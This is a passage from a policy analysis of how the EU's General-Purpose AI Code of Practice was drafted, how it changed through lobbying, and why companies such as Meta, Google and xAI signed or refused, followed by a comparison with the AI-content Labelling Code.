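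6. *Whether holdouts are punished.* The averted-law model contains no punishment for an individual holdout, since the law falls on everyone. The compliance model needs holdouts to receive more requests, more evaluations or larger fines than comparable signatories. If they do not, later decisions should turn against signing.

Some evidence goes against the second prediction. In the 33/50 programme, companies that had reduced their releases less beforehand were, if anything, more likely to join. Innes and Sam suggest these companies had more to gain from the EPA's technical help. A developer with weak safety practices might sign the GPAI Code for a similar reason, although it would have more work to do.

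The sixth prediction is hard to test because much of the Commission's contact with providers is confidential. Counting investigations could also mislead, because a company that refuses the code may also have weaker safeguards, which would give the Commission grounds to investigate it whether or not it had signed. A fair test would compare a company that refused to sign with a signatory whose models posed similar risks.

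### Reputation and politics

Neither calculation includes a company's reputation. A developer might sign the GPAI Code to reassure customers, even if signing cost more than refusing. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere, 1999) models a company whose customers cannot easily judge how clean its products are. The company may cut corners if it sells to them only once, but it can have reason to build a good reputation if it expects to deal with them repeatedly. Customers similarly struggle to judge the safety of an AI model.

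The provider's calculation can easily include reputation as a benefit of signing. If reputation is worth 10, a provider that would otherwise be 5 worse off by signing than by refusing will sign. But if the size of that benefit can be adjusted after the event, it can explain any signature. The explanation is testable only if it specifies which companies should care most about reputation, such as those that sell to cautious businesses.

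The American evidence gives only limited support to the idea that companies join voluntary programmes for their reputation. Innes and Sam found that companies selling directly to consumers were no more likely than others to join the 33/50 programme, which suggests that attracting environmentally minded customers was not a major motive. They found weak statistical evidence that companies in industries that faced boycotts were more likely to join, so companies may care more about avoiding bad publicity than earning good publicity.

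The compliance model's more serious omission is politics, which can change the law itself. The model treats the AI Act as fixed, but Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* reported that companies on both sides of the Atlantic asked the EU to "stop the clock" on it. A company that expects its lobbying to succeed has less reason to pay for compliance now. Part of the averted-law model therefore still applies after a law has passed, since companies can try to avert its enforcement or its next version.

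Some economists include politics in their models. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) presents a model in which the threat of a law depends on lobbying and companies may not fully keep their promises. Fleckinger and Glachant also tested a version of their model in which the firm lobbies against the law, and their main results held. But these models concern one government and the firms it regulates, and do not account for a foreign government that takes the companies' side.

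Pressure from the US government could affect the signing decision in two ways. It could make the Commission less willing to fine anyone, which the compliance model can represent as weaker enforcement. It could also discourage American companies from signing if they do not want to appear to support European regulation, but the model does not predict how strong this effect would be. If the pressure weakened enforcement in general, European and Asian developers would also have less reason to sign. If it mainly affected companies' relations with Washington, American developers would hold back while similar companies elsewhere signed.

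## Drafting the GPAI Code, September 2024 to July 2025

The platforms negotiated their first commitments on terrorist content and hate speech directly with officials, so they knew they could accept the wording before they promised anything. For the GPAI Code, the AI Office had thirteen outside experts write the text. AI companies could comment on each draft and refuse to sign the result, but they could not veto the text.

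### Who wrote the code

In July 2024 the AI Office invited interested organisations to take part in drawing up the code and independent experts to apply to be chairs. The European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) made the chairs responsible for synthesising what everyone else submitted. The AI Office chose five chairs and eight vice-chairs for their expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests at stake. It also wanted a balance of gender and geography.

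Nuria Oliver and the law professor Alexander Peukert led a working group on transparency and copyright. The other three groups dealt only with models with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald's group covered risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio's covered technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake's covered companies' internal governance. Three members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing of the appointments and the leaders' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2024). The people chosen came from institutions around the world, which answers at least part of that complaint.

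The process opened online on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, businesses that build on their models, rights holders, campaign groups and academics. They could speak at working group meetings or comment in writing, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

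The AI Office described its role as facilitating and coordinating, but it had more influence than that because it had picked the authors and, together with the AI Board, would later decide whether their code was adequate. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* describes the first draft as entirely the work of the chairs and vice-chairs, with support from the AI Office. The chairs had to satisfy the AI Office, because the code would have no legal use without its approval, and also companies, because the code would have little practical effect unless they signed it.

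### Separate meetings with model providers

Providers could attend the working groups like everyone else, but they also had their own workshops with the chairs in every drafting round. The first was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) set Chatham House rules for it, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it.

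The chairs based the first draft on the written consultation and this workshop, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The working groups first discussed the draft between 18 and 21 November. By then, rights holders and campaign groups had been able to submit written views, but only providers had attended a workshop of their own with the chairs.

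Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, made this a central complaint in a report published shortly before the May 2025 deadline. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* (2025), they wrote that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process" and that these companies, particularly American ones, had lobbied the Commission to weaken the code.

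When it announced the workshops, the Commission had explained that providers were the code's main addressees under the AI Act and that all participants would receive minutes. In March 2025, with only one drafting round left, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models.

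The Commission had a good reason to consult providers closely, since they know which tests are feasible and what they cost. But that was no reason to keep other participants from learning which company had asked for what. The minutes were "high-level" and the rules kept speakers anonymous, so a rights holder could read that providers objected to a measure but could not answer a particular company's argument. The complaint about access was therefore largely justified. Whether access also gave providers the text they wanted depends on what happened to individual provisions.

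### How three provisions changed

The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025.

| Provision | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks that signatories must always assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Five, still including discrimination | Discrimination becomes optional, manipulation stays | Four, including manipulation |
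| Outside assessment before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | For particular risks, under either of two conditions | For the whole model, unless it is sufficiently safe | Can be required if the model is riskier than those already on the EU market |
| Copyright | Three broad measures | 11 measures | Six measures, often requiring only "reasonable" or "best" efforts | Five measures in firmer wording |

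#### The list of systemic risks

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, the use of AI to automate AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed five, because the chairs treated automated AI research as part of the loss of human oversight. They also narrowed the description of manipulation by dropping the "oversimplification of knowledge".

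The AI Office wrote in a note to the second draft that "systemic risk" had to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that did not sign the code. It said the list might therefore belong in official guidelines instead, but the list stayed in the code.

After the third draft, seven MEPs who had led negotiations on the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They objected that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Despite their letter, the final code did not restore discrimination and gives special attention to four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.

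The chairs had a legal argument for taking discrimination off the main list. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and a much weaker model can also discriminate. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and three months earlier the second draft had treated discrimination as a systemic risk under it. The change also reduced the number of tests companies had to run, though it is unclear how hard any company pressed for it.

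The record on manipulation is clearer because Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) argued against including it on the main list. Microsoft wrote that manipulation depends heavily on the product a model is built into, which makes it hard to measure in the model itself, and that Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative techniques. It wanted the Code only to encourage signatories to consider manipulation, but the chairs kept it on the main list.

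#### Outside evaluation

The first draft would have committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing" before they released a systemic-risk model. The chairs had not decided who would count as an expert or when outside testing would be unnecessary, and they asked for comments on both.

In their comments, some participants wanted stricter requirements, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Providers pointed out that few qualified assessors existed, and feared that they would in effect need the assessors' permission to release a model. In the second draft, the chairs therefore limited the commitment to particular risks, and required outside assessment only if a provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A provider that searched in good faith and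 found nobody suitable could do the assessment internally and explain why. It could also disagree with the assessors, as long as it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office. This largely removed the danger that assessors could block a release.

The third draft was stricter, requiring outside assessment of the whole model unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently safe. Microsoft wanted this commitment to be optional because recital 114 of the Act allows internal or external testing. It was willing to have the Code encourage outside assessment if a model posed additional risks, the company lacked expertise, and a qualified assessor was available.

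Under the final code, providers may have to bring in outside evaluators when a model's risks exceed those of models already on the EU market, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025). This was a compromise. A company can avoid outside evaluation if its model is no more dangerous than its competitors', which probably helps companies slightly behind the leaders. The exemption will be harder to use for a company with the most capable model on the market, where an independent check matters most.

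#### Copyright

EU law lets companies copy publicly available works for data mining unless the rights holder has reserved the right. A common way to reserve it is robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages of a website to leave alone. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) explains that rights holders wanted strict technical duties to respect such reservations, while providers wanted more freedom. Rights holders also complained that robots.txt was not designed for this purpose and gave them too few options, but they could not agree on a replacement.

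All the drafts required signatories to obey robots.txt. The larger changes were in how much effort their other duties required. *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, compares the third draft with the final code and finds that the chairs replaced promises of "best efforts" with firm commitments. A signatory must now handle complaints from rights holders within a reasonable time and use appropriate technical safeguards to stop its model reproducing protected works. Freshfields concludes that the final version "significantly raises the bar for compliance".

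That conclusion holds for the wording since March, but the comparison changes if it includes the second draft. Under that draft, a company that obtained a dataset from someone else would have promised to make reasonable efforts to check it for copyright problems, by examining random samples if necessary. None of the five final measures contains this duty. A company that collects its own data must follow detailed rules, while one that obtains the same material from a third party has only its general duty to comply with copyright law.

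The rule on piracy sites became firmer but narrower. The first draft called for "reasonable measures" to exclude pirated sources. The final code contains an unqualified promise not to collect material from piracy sites, but it covers only those that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) recognise as persistent commercial infringers. This is easier for a company to follow and for an official to check, but a rights holder who finds a new pirate site must get a court or authority to recognise it before the promise applies.

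#### Security and publication

Two other changes favoured providers more clearly. The third draft set a minimum level of security against model theft. This level, SL3 on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND, meant protection against well-resourced attackers other than states. In the final code, each company defines and justifies its own security goal, and SL3 is only an optional reference point.

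The first draft also committed companies to publishing their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, with sensitive parts removed. Under the final code, companies publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company need not publish them for a model as safe as one it has already assessed. Outsiders therefore have less material to judge whether a company keeps its promises, although the AI Office receives the full documents.

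### What the final code requires

The final code has three chapters, with three measures on transparency, five on copyright and 32 on safety. The safety measures apply only to providers of systemic-risk models, so other providers need to follow only eight of the 40.

Under the transparency chapter, a company documents how it built a model, where the training data came from, and how much computing power and energy it used. It can record this on a standard form or in another format, and must keep the documents for ten years after the model's release. Businesses that build on the model receive some of the information automatically, while the AI Office receives its share only on request. If those businesses need more information to understand the model or meet their own legal duties, the company normally has 14 days to supply it.

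The copyright chapter requires each signatory to have a single written copyright policy for all its models. Signatories must obey robots.txt and other machine-readable rights reservations that are technically workable and widely used. They must not bypass paywalls or other technical barriers, and they must avoid listed piracy sites. They must also prohibit infringing uses of their models and give rights holders a contact point for complaints.

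The safety chapter has ten commitments. A company writes a framework for managing systemic risks and updates it at least once a year. For each model, it identifies the risks, tests for them, estimates how likely and serious they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. It sends the AI Office a report before release and, for its most capable models, generally updates the report every six months. It must also protect the model from theft and make named parts of the organisation responsible for risk.

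Serious incidents have the tightest deadlines. A company must send a first report within two, five, ten or 15 days, depending on the harm, and then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the problem.

Companies set many of the standards themselves, including the criteria for acceptable risk and the security goal, and must justify both to the AI Office. Two signatories could therefore follow every step and still reach different decisions about similar models. The chairs were writing for models that did not yet exist and wanted to leave room for better methods, although a fixed limit would be easier to enforce.

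Much of the safety chapter was familiar to the leading developers. The Center for AI Safety notes that the chapter formalises practices such as publishing safety frameworks and system cards (public reports on a model's abilities and tests). For a company that already did these things, the main new work was probably reporting to the AI Office, meeting the incident deadlines and arranging outside evaluation.

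### The claim that the drafts went beyond the Act

Industry groups criticised the third draft even though it was simpler than the second. The chairs had removed the numerical performance indicators, but the draft still contained 16 commitments for systemic-risk models. The German industry federation BDI wrote in *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that reporting and compliance costs threatened innovation and investment. Twelve European digital associations called the draft an encouraging but insufficient step, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* (2025).

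Microsoft made the legal objection in the most detail. Besides objecting to outside assessment, it argued that the Act gave no basis for requiring companies to document the computing power a model uses in operation, since the Act covers only the power used in development. It also argued that the Act gave no basis for requiring reports on "near misses", incidents that almost caused serious harm, because the Act requires reports only on incidents that did cause such harm.

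Microsoft also lobbied the German government. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), an entry in Germany's public lobbying register, shows that Microsoft sent its paper on the third draft to the economy ministry on 8 April 2025, and sent five other papers on the AI Act between December 2024 and June 2025. Member states sit on the AI Board, which at the time shared responsibility for assessing the code, so a government persuaded by Microsoft could raise the same objections there.

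The chairs had replied to part of this argument in the second draft, writing that their conditions for outside assessment matched their reading of recital 114. Microsoft was right that the Act does not make outside testing compulsory in every case. But a provider that prefers internal testing can decline the code and show by other means that its tests are good enough. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* adds that codes can translate legal duties into technical steps, but can also spread good practice and let companies commit to more than the minimum.

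This reply is weaker because a company that declines to sign the code can expect more questions from the Commission, including about measures in the code that go further than the Act.

The final version satisfied some of the critics. The chairs cut the 16 safety commitments to ten, mostly by merging them. The Business Software Alliance's *BSA Reaction to EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) welcomed a more flexible and workable text. Bitkom, the German digital association, found the code simpler and closer to the law than the early drafts in *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), but still warned of difficult risk assessments and a lot of bureaucracy. Other technology companies still said the code went beyond the Act, and Meta gave this as a reason for refusing to sign.

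Marcelin and Apraxine report that civil society groups and rights holders also acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied. The two MEPs who led Parliament's working group on the Act welcomed the code as a first step in managing the risks of powerful models, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025).

Providers' better access evidently did not let them dictate the text. Microsoft failed to get manipulation removed from the main list or outside assessment made purely optional, while the MEPs and rights holders also lost on points that mattered to them. However, one company's paper on one draft is limited evidence, and providers may have blocked other measures in the workshops before anyone put them in writing.

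### American criticism and the calls for a pause

In February 2025, while the chairs were revising the second draft, US Vice President JD Vance criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" at an AI summit in Paris. According to *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025), he said that international rules should foster AI "rather than strangle it". He objected to the European approach in general, so the chairs could not have satisfied him by rewriting a particular measure.

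The Commission kept to the Act's timetable, but its priorities were changing. In April 2025 it published a plan to make Europe a leader in AI, partly by cutting red tape. Marcelin and Apraxine connect this with former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. American pressure may have made the Commission more cautious, but it already had reasons within Europe to want simpler rules. The chairs had to turn a law passed under the previous Commission into detailed measures while the new one was promising to simplify.

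The drafting also ran late. The chairs had planned to publish the third draft in February but took almost another month to deal with comments and make the text legally sound, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*. The Commission then missed the legal deadline of 2 May for the final version. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* (2025) describes the drafting by then as controversial and beset by criticism and intense lobbying. Companies ended up with 23 days to study the code before their duties began, instead of the three months originally planned.

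The code's delay helped those who wanted to suspend the law. Forty large businesses signed a "Stop the Clock" petition for a pause. In July 2025 a group representing Apple, Google and Meta, together with several European companies, asked for a delay of at least two years because companies did not know how to comply. This was a fair complaint about the code, which was meant to tell them how, but a weaker argument for a two-year delay because the code was almost finished.

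The Commission refused to move the legal deadlines, but it was willing to discuss the code's starting date and suggested the end of 2025. This offered companies some relief without a new vote in Parliament and the Council. It was also consistent with the leniency that the Commission later promised new signatories.

### Common rules as a threat

If no code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have adopted common rules binding every provider. This was a stronger power than it held in 2017, when it publicly gave platforms a deadline, but the Commission made much less public use of it.

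The Commission's page on the drafting process and its announcement of the third draft present the code as a way to demonstrate compliance. Neither mentions common rules, although the page lists approval of the code by implementing act as a possible last step. When the Commission published the final version, it promoted the code as offering less paperwork and more legal certainty. In public it relied on these advantages of signing, though officials may have raised the fallback of common rules in private meetings.

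It would have been awkward for the Commission to threaten providers with common rules. In 2017 each platform could at least improve its own record before the deadline, but in 2025 no single provider could complete or stop the code by changing its own conduct, because the chairs controlled whether it was finished. A company that lobbied to delay the code would have risked getting rules it could not decline, but the Act allowed the Commission to adopt such rules without obliging it to. The Commission would also have needed to get a draft past a committee of member states, and to write new binding rules in the same year that it was promising businesses fewer of them.

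Companies did not act as if they feared common rules. If they had expected a failed code to lead quickly to something stricter, they would have had good reason to help the chairs finish. But many still wanted substantial changes in the spring of 2025, and in July some asked for the law itself to be postponed. They may have assumed that the chairs would finish anyway.

The Commission's fallback power to write common rules may have had more effect on the code's drafters and the AI Office. The Commission found the final code adequate only a day before it could have used that power. But the providers' legal duties also began on 2 August, so officials had to hurry whether or not they intended to write common rules. Those duties also made a further threat less necessary, because a provider that disliked the code would still have to comply with the Act from that date.

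## Who signed and who refused, July 2025 to July 2026

The French developer Mistral was the first leading AI company to promise to sign the GPAI Code. OpenAI followed on 11 July 2025, a day after the Commission published the text, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* made signing conditional on the AI Board approving the current version, because the Board and the Commission had not yet decided whether the code was adequate.

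OpenAI had commercial reasons to commit to the code early. In the same announcement, it said that EU countries were among its top markets and that it wanted to help build data centres, supply schools and work with European governments. It also presented the code as a continuation of its own practice, citing its framework for managing severe risks and the reports it publishes with major models. By that account, signing would change little apart from adding new reporting to the AI Office.

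### A refusal, a reluctant signature and a partial one

Other companies took longer to decide. Agence Europe reported that Meta and Google wanted to study the text first. CCIA Europe, a trade body that represents both, complained that without improvements signatories "remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories", while the Commission was promising that signatories would be better off. CCIA's members evidently did not all share its view, since Amazon and Google went on to sign.

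Meta refused to sign the code on 18 July. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Kroet, in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, quotes his complaints that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also sided with the European businesses that had criticised the rules, and said over-reach would slow the development of the most advanced models in Europe. Meta rejected all three chapters of the code, although MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) pointed out that the Commission had by then clarified that a company could opt out of individual chapters.

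Google announced on 30 July that it would sign. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* calls the final text an improvement on the early drafts but says the company was still worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Though Google signed, its complaints are more specific than Kaplan's.

xAI announced the next day that it would sign the safety and security chapter. Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes its statement that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an over-reach. The compliance model predicts this kind of choice when a company finds one chapter much more burdensome than its own alternative. It explains the missing copyright signature better than the missing transparency signature,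 because xAI made only a general complaint about everything outside safety and copyright.

The Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. The same day, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That accusation is hard to accept literally because Meta refused, but the Commission had deliberately made refusing less comfortable.

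### A shorter list a year later

The first list had 26 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Germany's Aleph Alpha, Canada's Cohere and some little-known firms. The European Commission listed xAI separately because it signed only the safety chapter.

| List | Full signatories | Added since the previous list | Removed since the previous list |
|---|---|---|---|
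| August 2025 | 26 | – | – |
| April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA | None |
| August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |

The eight that disappeared were all still among the 28 names on the European Commission's list in mid-April 2026 but had gone by 1 August, the day before the Commission could begin to impose fines. None is a leading developer of general-purpose AI models. One of them, re-inventa, was first listed as Re-AuditIA.

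The European Commission published the shorter list without explaining the removals, and the companies do not seem to have explained them either. The code is open to any "potential future provider", so a small firm could sign it in 2025 without having a model on the market. Such a firm had no duties to show compliance with, so signing had little benefit once enforcement was close and might have brought questions from the AI Office. The firms may have withdrawn for that reason, which the code allows at any time. But the AI Office may equally have removed firms that did not develop models, and some of the eight may have closed or changed their plans.

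Whatever caused it, the drop from 26 signatories to 21 makes the loss of support look larger than it was. Every well-known developer on the first list was still a signatory a year later, so the GPAI Code had no departure comparable to Twitter's exit from the disinformation code.

xAI's partial signature survived a change of ownership. By May 2026 the company was a subsidiary of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In the documents for its planned sale of shares, SpaceX named the AI Act among the regulatory risks that xAI faced, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). In September the European Commission still listed xAI under its old name and for the safety chapter alone. SpaceX had therefore neither withdrawn the signature nor extended it to the other chapters. It may never have had to decide, since a subsidiary can remain a signatory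 when its owner changes.

### The developers that never signed

Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed. Apple and Nvidia, which also train large models, have not signed either. TechInformed noted in August 2025 that no Chinese developer had signed, and this was still true a year later, although companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot had released models that people in Europe could download.

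A Chinese provider that places a model on the EU market has the same duties as a European one, but it may have less reason to sign. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and those with only smaller open models are mostly exempt from the duties that the transparency chapter helps signatories show they meet.

Enforcement may matter too. A company with no offices or significant revenue in the EU has less to fear from a fine, because the Commission would struggle to collect it. In the compliance model, fewer companies sign when they expect to lose less by refusing. This is an inference from the companies' situation because, unlike Meta, they have not explained why they did not sign. Some may have given the code little attention, as some small file-sharing sites probably did with the EU Internet Forum.

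### Why Meta refused

Kaplan's legal explanation had some basis. Microsoft had argued during the drafting that the Act did not require outside evaluation of models, and the final code can still require it. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the code's text describes it as guidance that helps providers meet existing duties "without creating new ones", but that general disclaimer does not settle whether a particular measure goes further than the Act.

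Other companies had similar objections and signed, which weakens the legal explanation. Microsoft had set out its complaints in much more detail than Kaplan, who did not name any measure he objected to. Google thought the code departed from copyright law. Meta could also have signed only the chapters it found acceptable. The transparency chapter has just three measures, none of them on outside evaluation, so a company that objected to outside evaluation could still have signed it. Since Meta signed no chapter, it either found fault with all of them or did not want to endorse the code at all.

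Meta may also have refused to sign because of its open models. In 2025 the company was best known among AI developers for its Llama models, whose weights anyone could download. A developer that has released weights cannot recall the copies if it later discovers a danger, so a code built on continuous risk management might suit it badly. But Mistral, which also publishes weights, signed the code, and so did the French companies Pleias and LINAGORA, which promote open models. Kaplan did not mention open models in his statement.

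Meta's later conduct further weakens the explanation that openness was the main obstacle to signing. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported in September 2026 that Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights. Openness should have mattered less for a model that Meta was keeping closed, at least for the time being, yet the company was still not on the list of signatories that month.

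Meta also had existing disputes with Brussels. The Commission had been investigating Facebook and Instagram under the Digital Services Act since April 2024, and a company under investigation might see a further voluntary commitment as another source of evidence against it. xAI's behaviour suggests this is not a general rule, since it signed the safety chapter even though its sister company X had been under investigation since December 2023. The Commission fined X in December 2025 and later ordered it to preserve all documents about xAI's chatbot Grok until the end of 2026, as The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026* reports, but xAI kept its signature.

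Facebook and Instagram signed the EU's revised hate-speech code in January 2025, while Meta was under investigation and six months before Kaplan's refusal. The disputes may have made Meta more suspicious of the Commission, but they did not stop it from making voluntary commitments.

The company had political support in the US if it wanted to refuse. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) describes the Trump administration as a staunch opponent of the EU's approach. Even after a trade deal with the EU that summer, the US commerce secretary left open further talks about Europe's "attack on our tech companies". A company that expected the US government to defend it could reasonably think the Commission would hesitate to punish a refusal.

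The same government could equally have defended Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which signed. In September 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, the Commission announced the first 100 or so signatories of the AI Pact, a voluntary initiative to apply the AI Act's principles early. IR-IA's *EU announces 100 signatories for AI Pact* notes that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had joined, while Meta and Apple had not. Political support may have made Meta's refusal in 2025 less risky, but it cannot have caused its refusal to join the Pact in 2024.

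None of these explanations distinguishes Meta from the companies that signed. The legal one is favored by the fact that Meta gave it at the time, but several could well be true together. A company with ordinary legal objections may act on them if it also distrusts the regulator and expects political cover. Meta's response in July 2026 is a better test, because the company then faced a second code under the same law.

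### Meta signs the Labelling Code

Article 50 of the AI Act covers the output of AI systems rather than the models behind them. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Businesses and other organisations that use such systems professionally (deployers) must visibly label deepfakes and some AI-generated texts on matters of public interest.

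To help companies comply, the Commission organised a second code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (Labelling Code). Six independent experts wrote it over three rounds of consultation with more than 187 participants, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Work began in September 2025, and the Commission published the text on 10 June 2026. Section 1 is for providers and Section 2 is for deployers.

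OpenAI announced its support a day later, as it had for the GPAI Code. Google said on 24 July that it would sign. Meta (2026) wrote on Tuesday 28 July that it had confirmed its decision earlier that week. It probably did so on Monday, the last day for companies to get on the initial list. Meta also warned that too many labels could overwhelm people and that the rules could become more complex for providers.

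About 190 organisations had signed the Labelling Code by the end of July, and 266 had signed by 18 November. These totals are a poor guide to whether it was more popular with AI developers than the GPAI Code, because far more kinds of organisation could join. The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories includes Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and many advertising agencies. Of the 266 signatories, 219 signed the section for deployers and 103 the section for providers, so 56 signed both.

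Meta signed only Section 1. It arguably has duties under both sections, since it supplies generative tools and publishes its own material, and the Commission invites organisations with both roles to sign the whole code. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed only Section 1, so Meta's choice does not indicate particular reluctance.

### The two codes side by side

| | GPAI Code | Labelling Code, Section 1 |
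|---|---|---|
| Main work for a large provider | Risk assessments, reports to the AI Office, incident deadlines, model documentation, a copyright policy | Metadata and watermarks in AI output, a free detection tool |
| Meta's existing practice | Its own safety framework | Labels on AI content, work on a shared metadata standard, a trial detection tool |
| Legal effect | An accepted way to demonstrate compliance | The same |
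| What a company can leave out | Whole chapters | The other section, but no individual commitment |
| Supervision | The Commission | The AI Office and national authorities |
| Start of the duties | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| First possible fines | 2 August 2026 for new models, a year later for older ones | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for the marking of output from older ones |

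#### Cost

Neither Meta nor the Commission has published an estimate of what the codes would cost the company, so a comparison has to rely on their requirements. Section 1 is narrower but still demanding. PPC Land (2026), a news site about digital advertising, reports that images, audio and video need both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Text of more than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words that a language model processes) also needs a watermark, although according to the code this is less reliable for shorter passages.

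A provider must also let the public, researchers and journalists check content with its detection tool for free. Only providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge, and only in limited circumstances. The provider must delete anything people submit as soon as the check is finished. By 2 February 2027 it must make its detection tool work with those of other companies, for example by joining a shared system.

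Most of this work is engineering, and a company can tell when much of it is finished. The GPAI Code's safety chapter instead requires repeated judgements about acceptable risk, and it gives officials far more insight into a company's unreleased products. For Meta this is probably the more expensive commitment, although cost is not the only reason a company might dislike such scrutiny.

#### Overlap with existing practice

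Meta presented the Labelling Code as a continuation of its existing practice. It said its approach to labelling AI-generated content dated from February 2024 and pointed to a research demonstration of a tool that checks whether Meta AI made an image. Meta also takes part in the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that develops a standard for recording a file's origin in its metadata.

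OpenAI had a similar head start. According to OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), the company began adding C2PA metadata to images in 2024 and later combined it with invisible watermarks. OpenAI explains that one method is not enough because a screenshot or a change of file format can destroy the metadata. Both companies had done more with images than the code required them to do with text, so signing probably meant new work for them as well.

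A company that already complies with the law can prove this without signing a code. Existing practice makes signing attractive mainly when it uses the code's methods, because the company then has fewer differences to explain. Metadata based on an industry standard is a good example. Meta had also published a framework for the risks of its most capable models in February 2025, but the GPAI Code required more than a framework, and a company's own way of assessing risks is less likely than a shared file format to match a common procedure.

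#### Legal effect

The formal benefit is almost the same, and the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) repeats the warnings to non-signatories about gap analyses and extra requests for information. The Commission's 27 July deadline applied only to the initial list, and the amended Act gives codes no presumption of compliance. PPC Land wrote instead that companies had to sign by 22 July to obtain one.

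Two smaller differences favoured the Labelling Code. The Commission said the code clearly distinguished measures the Act requires from purely voluntary ones. This addresses the kind of objection Kaplan made in 2025 about measures that went beyond the Act. The signature form also made every signature conditional on a positive adequacy assessment, so no company had to add that condition itself, as OpenAI had in 2025.

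The number of regulators may have mattered more. A provider that rejects the GPAI Code has to convince only the Commission, while national authorities also judge compliance with Article 50. A company that uses its own labelling methods might therefore have to defend them in several countries. The Labelling Code offers a method that all of them recognise. The Code's value to Meta depends on which authority supervises which product. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports only that the AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share the work.

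#### The date of enforcement

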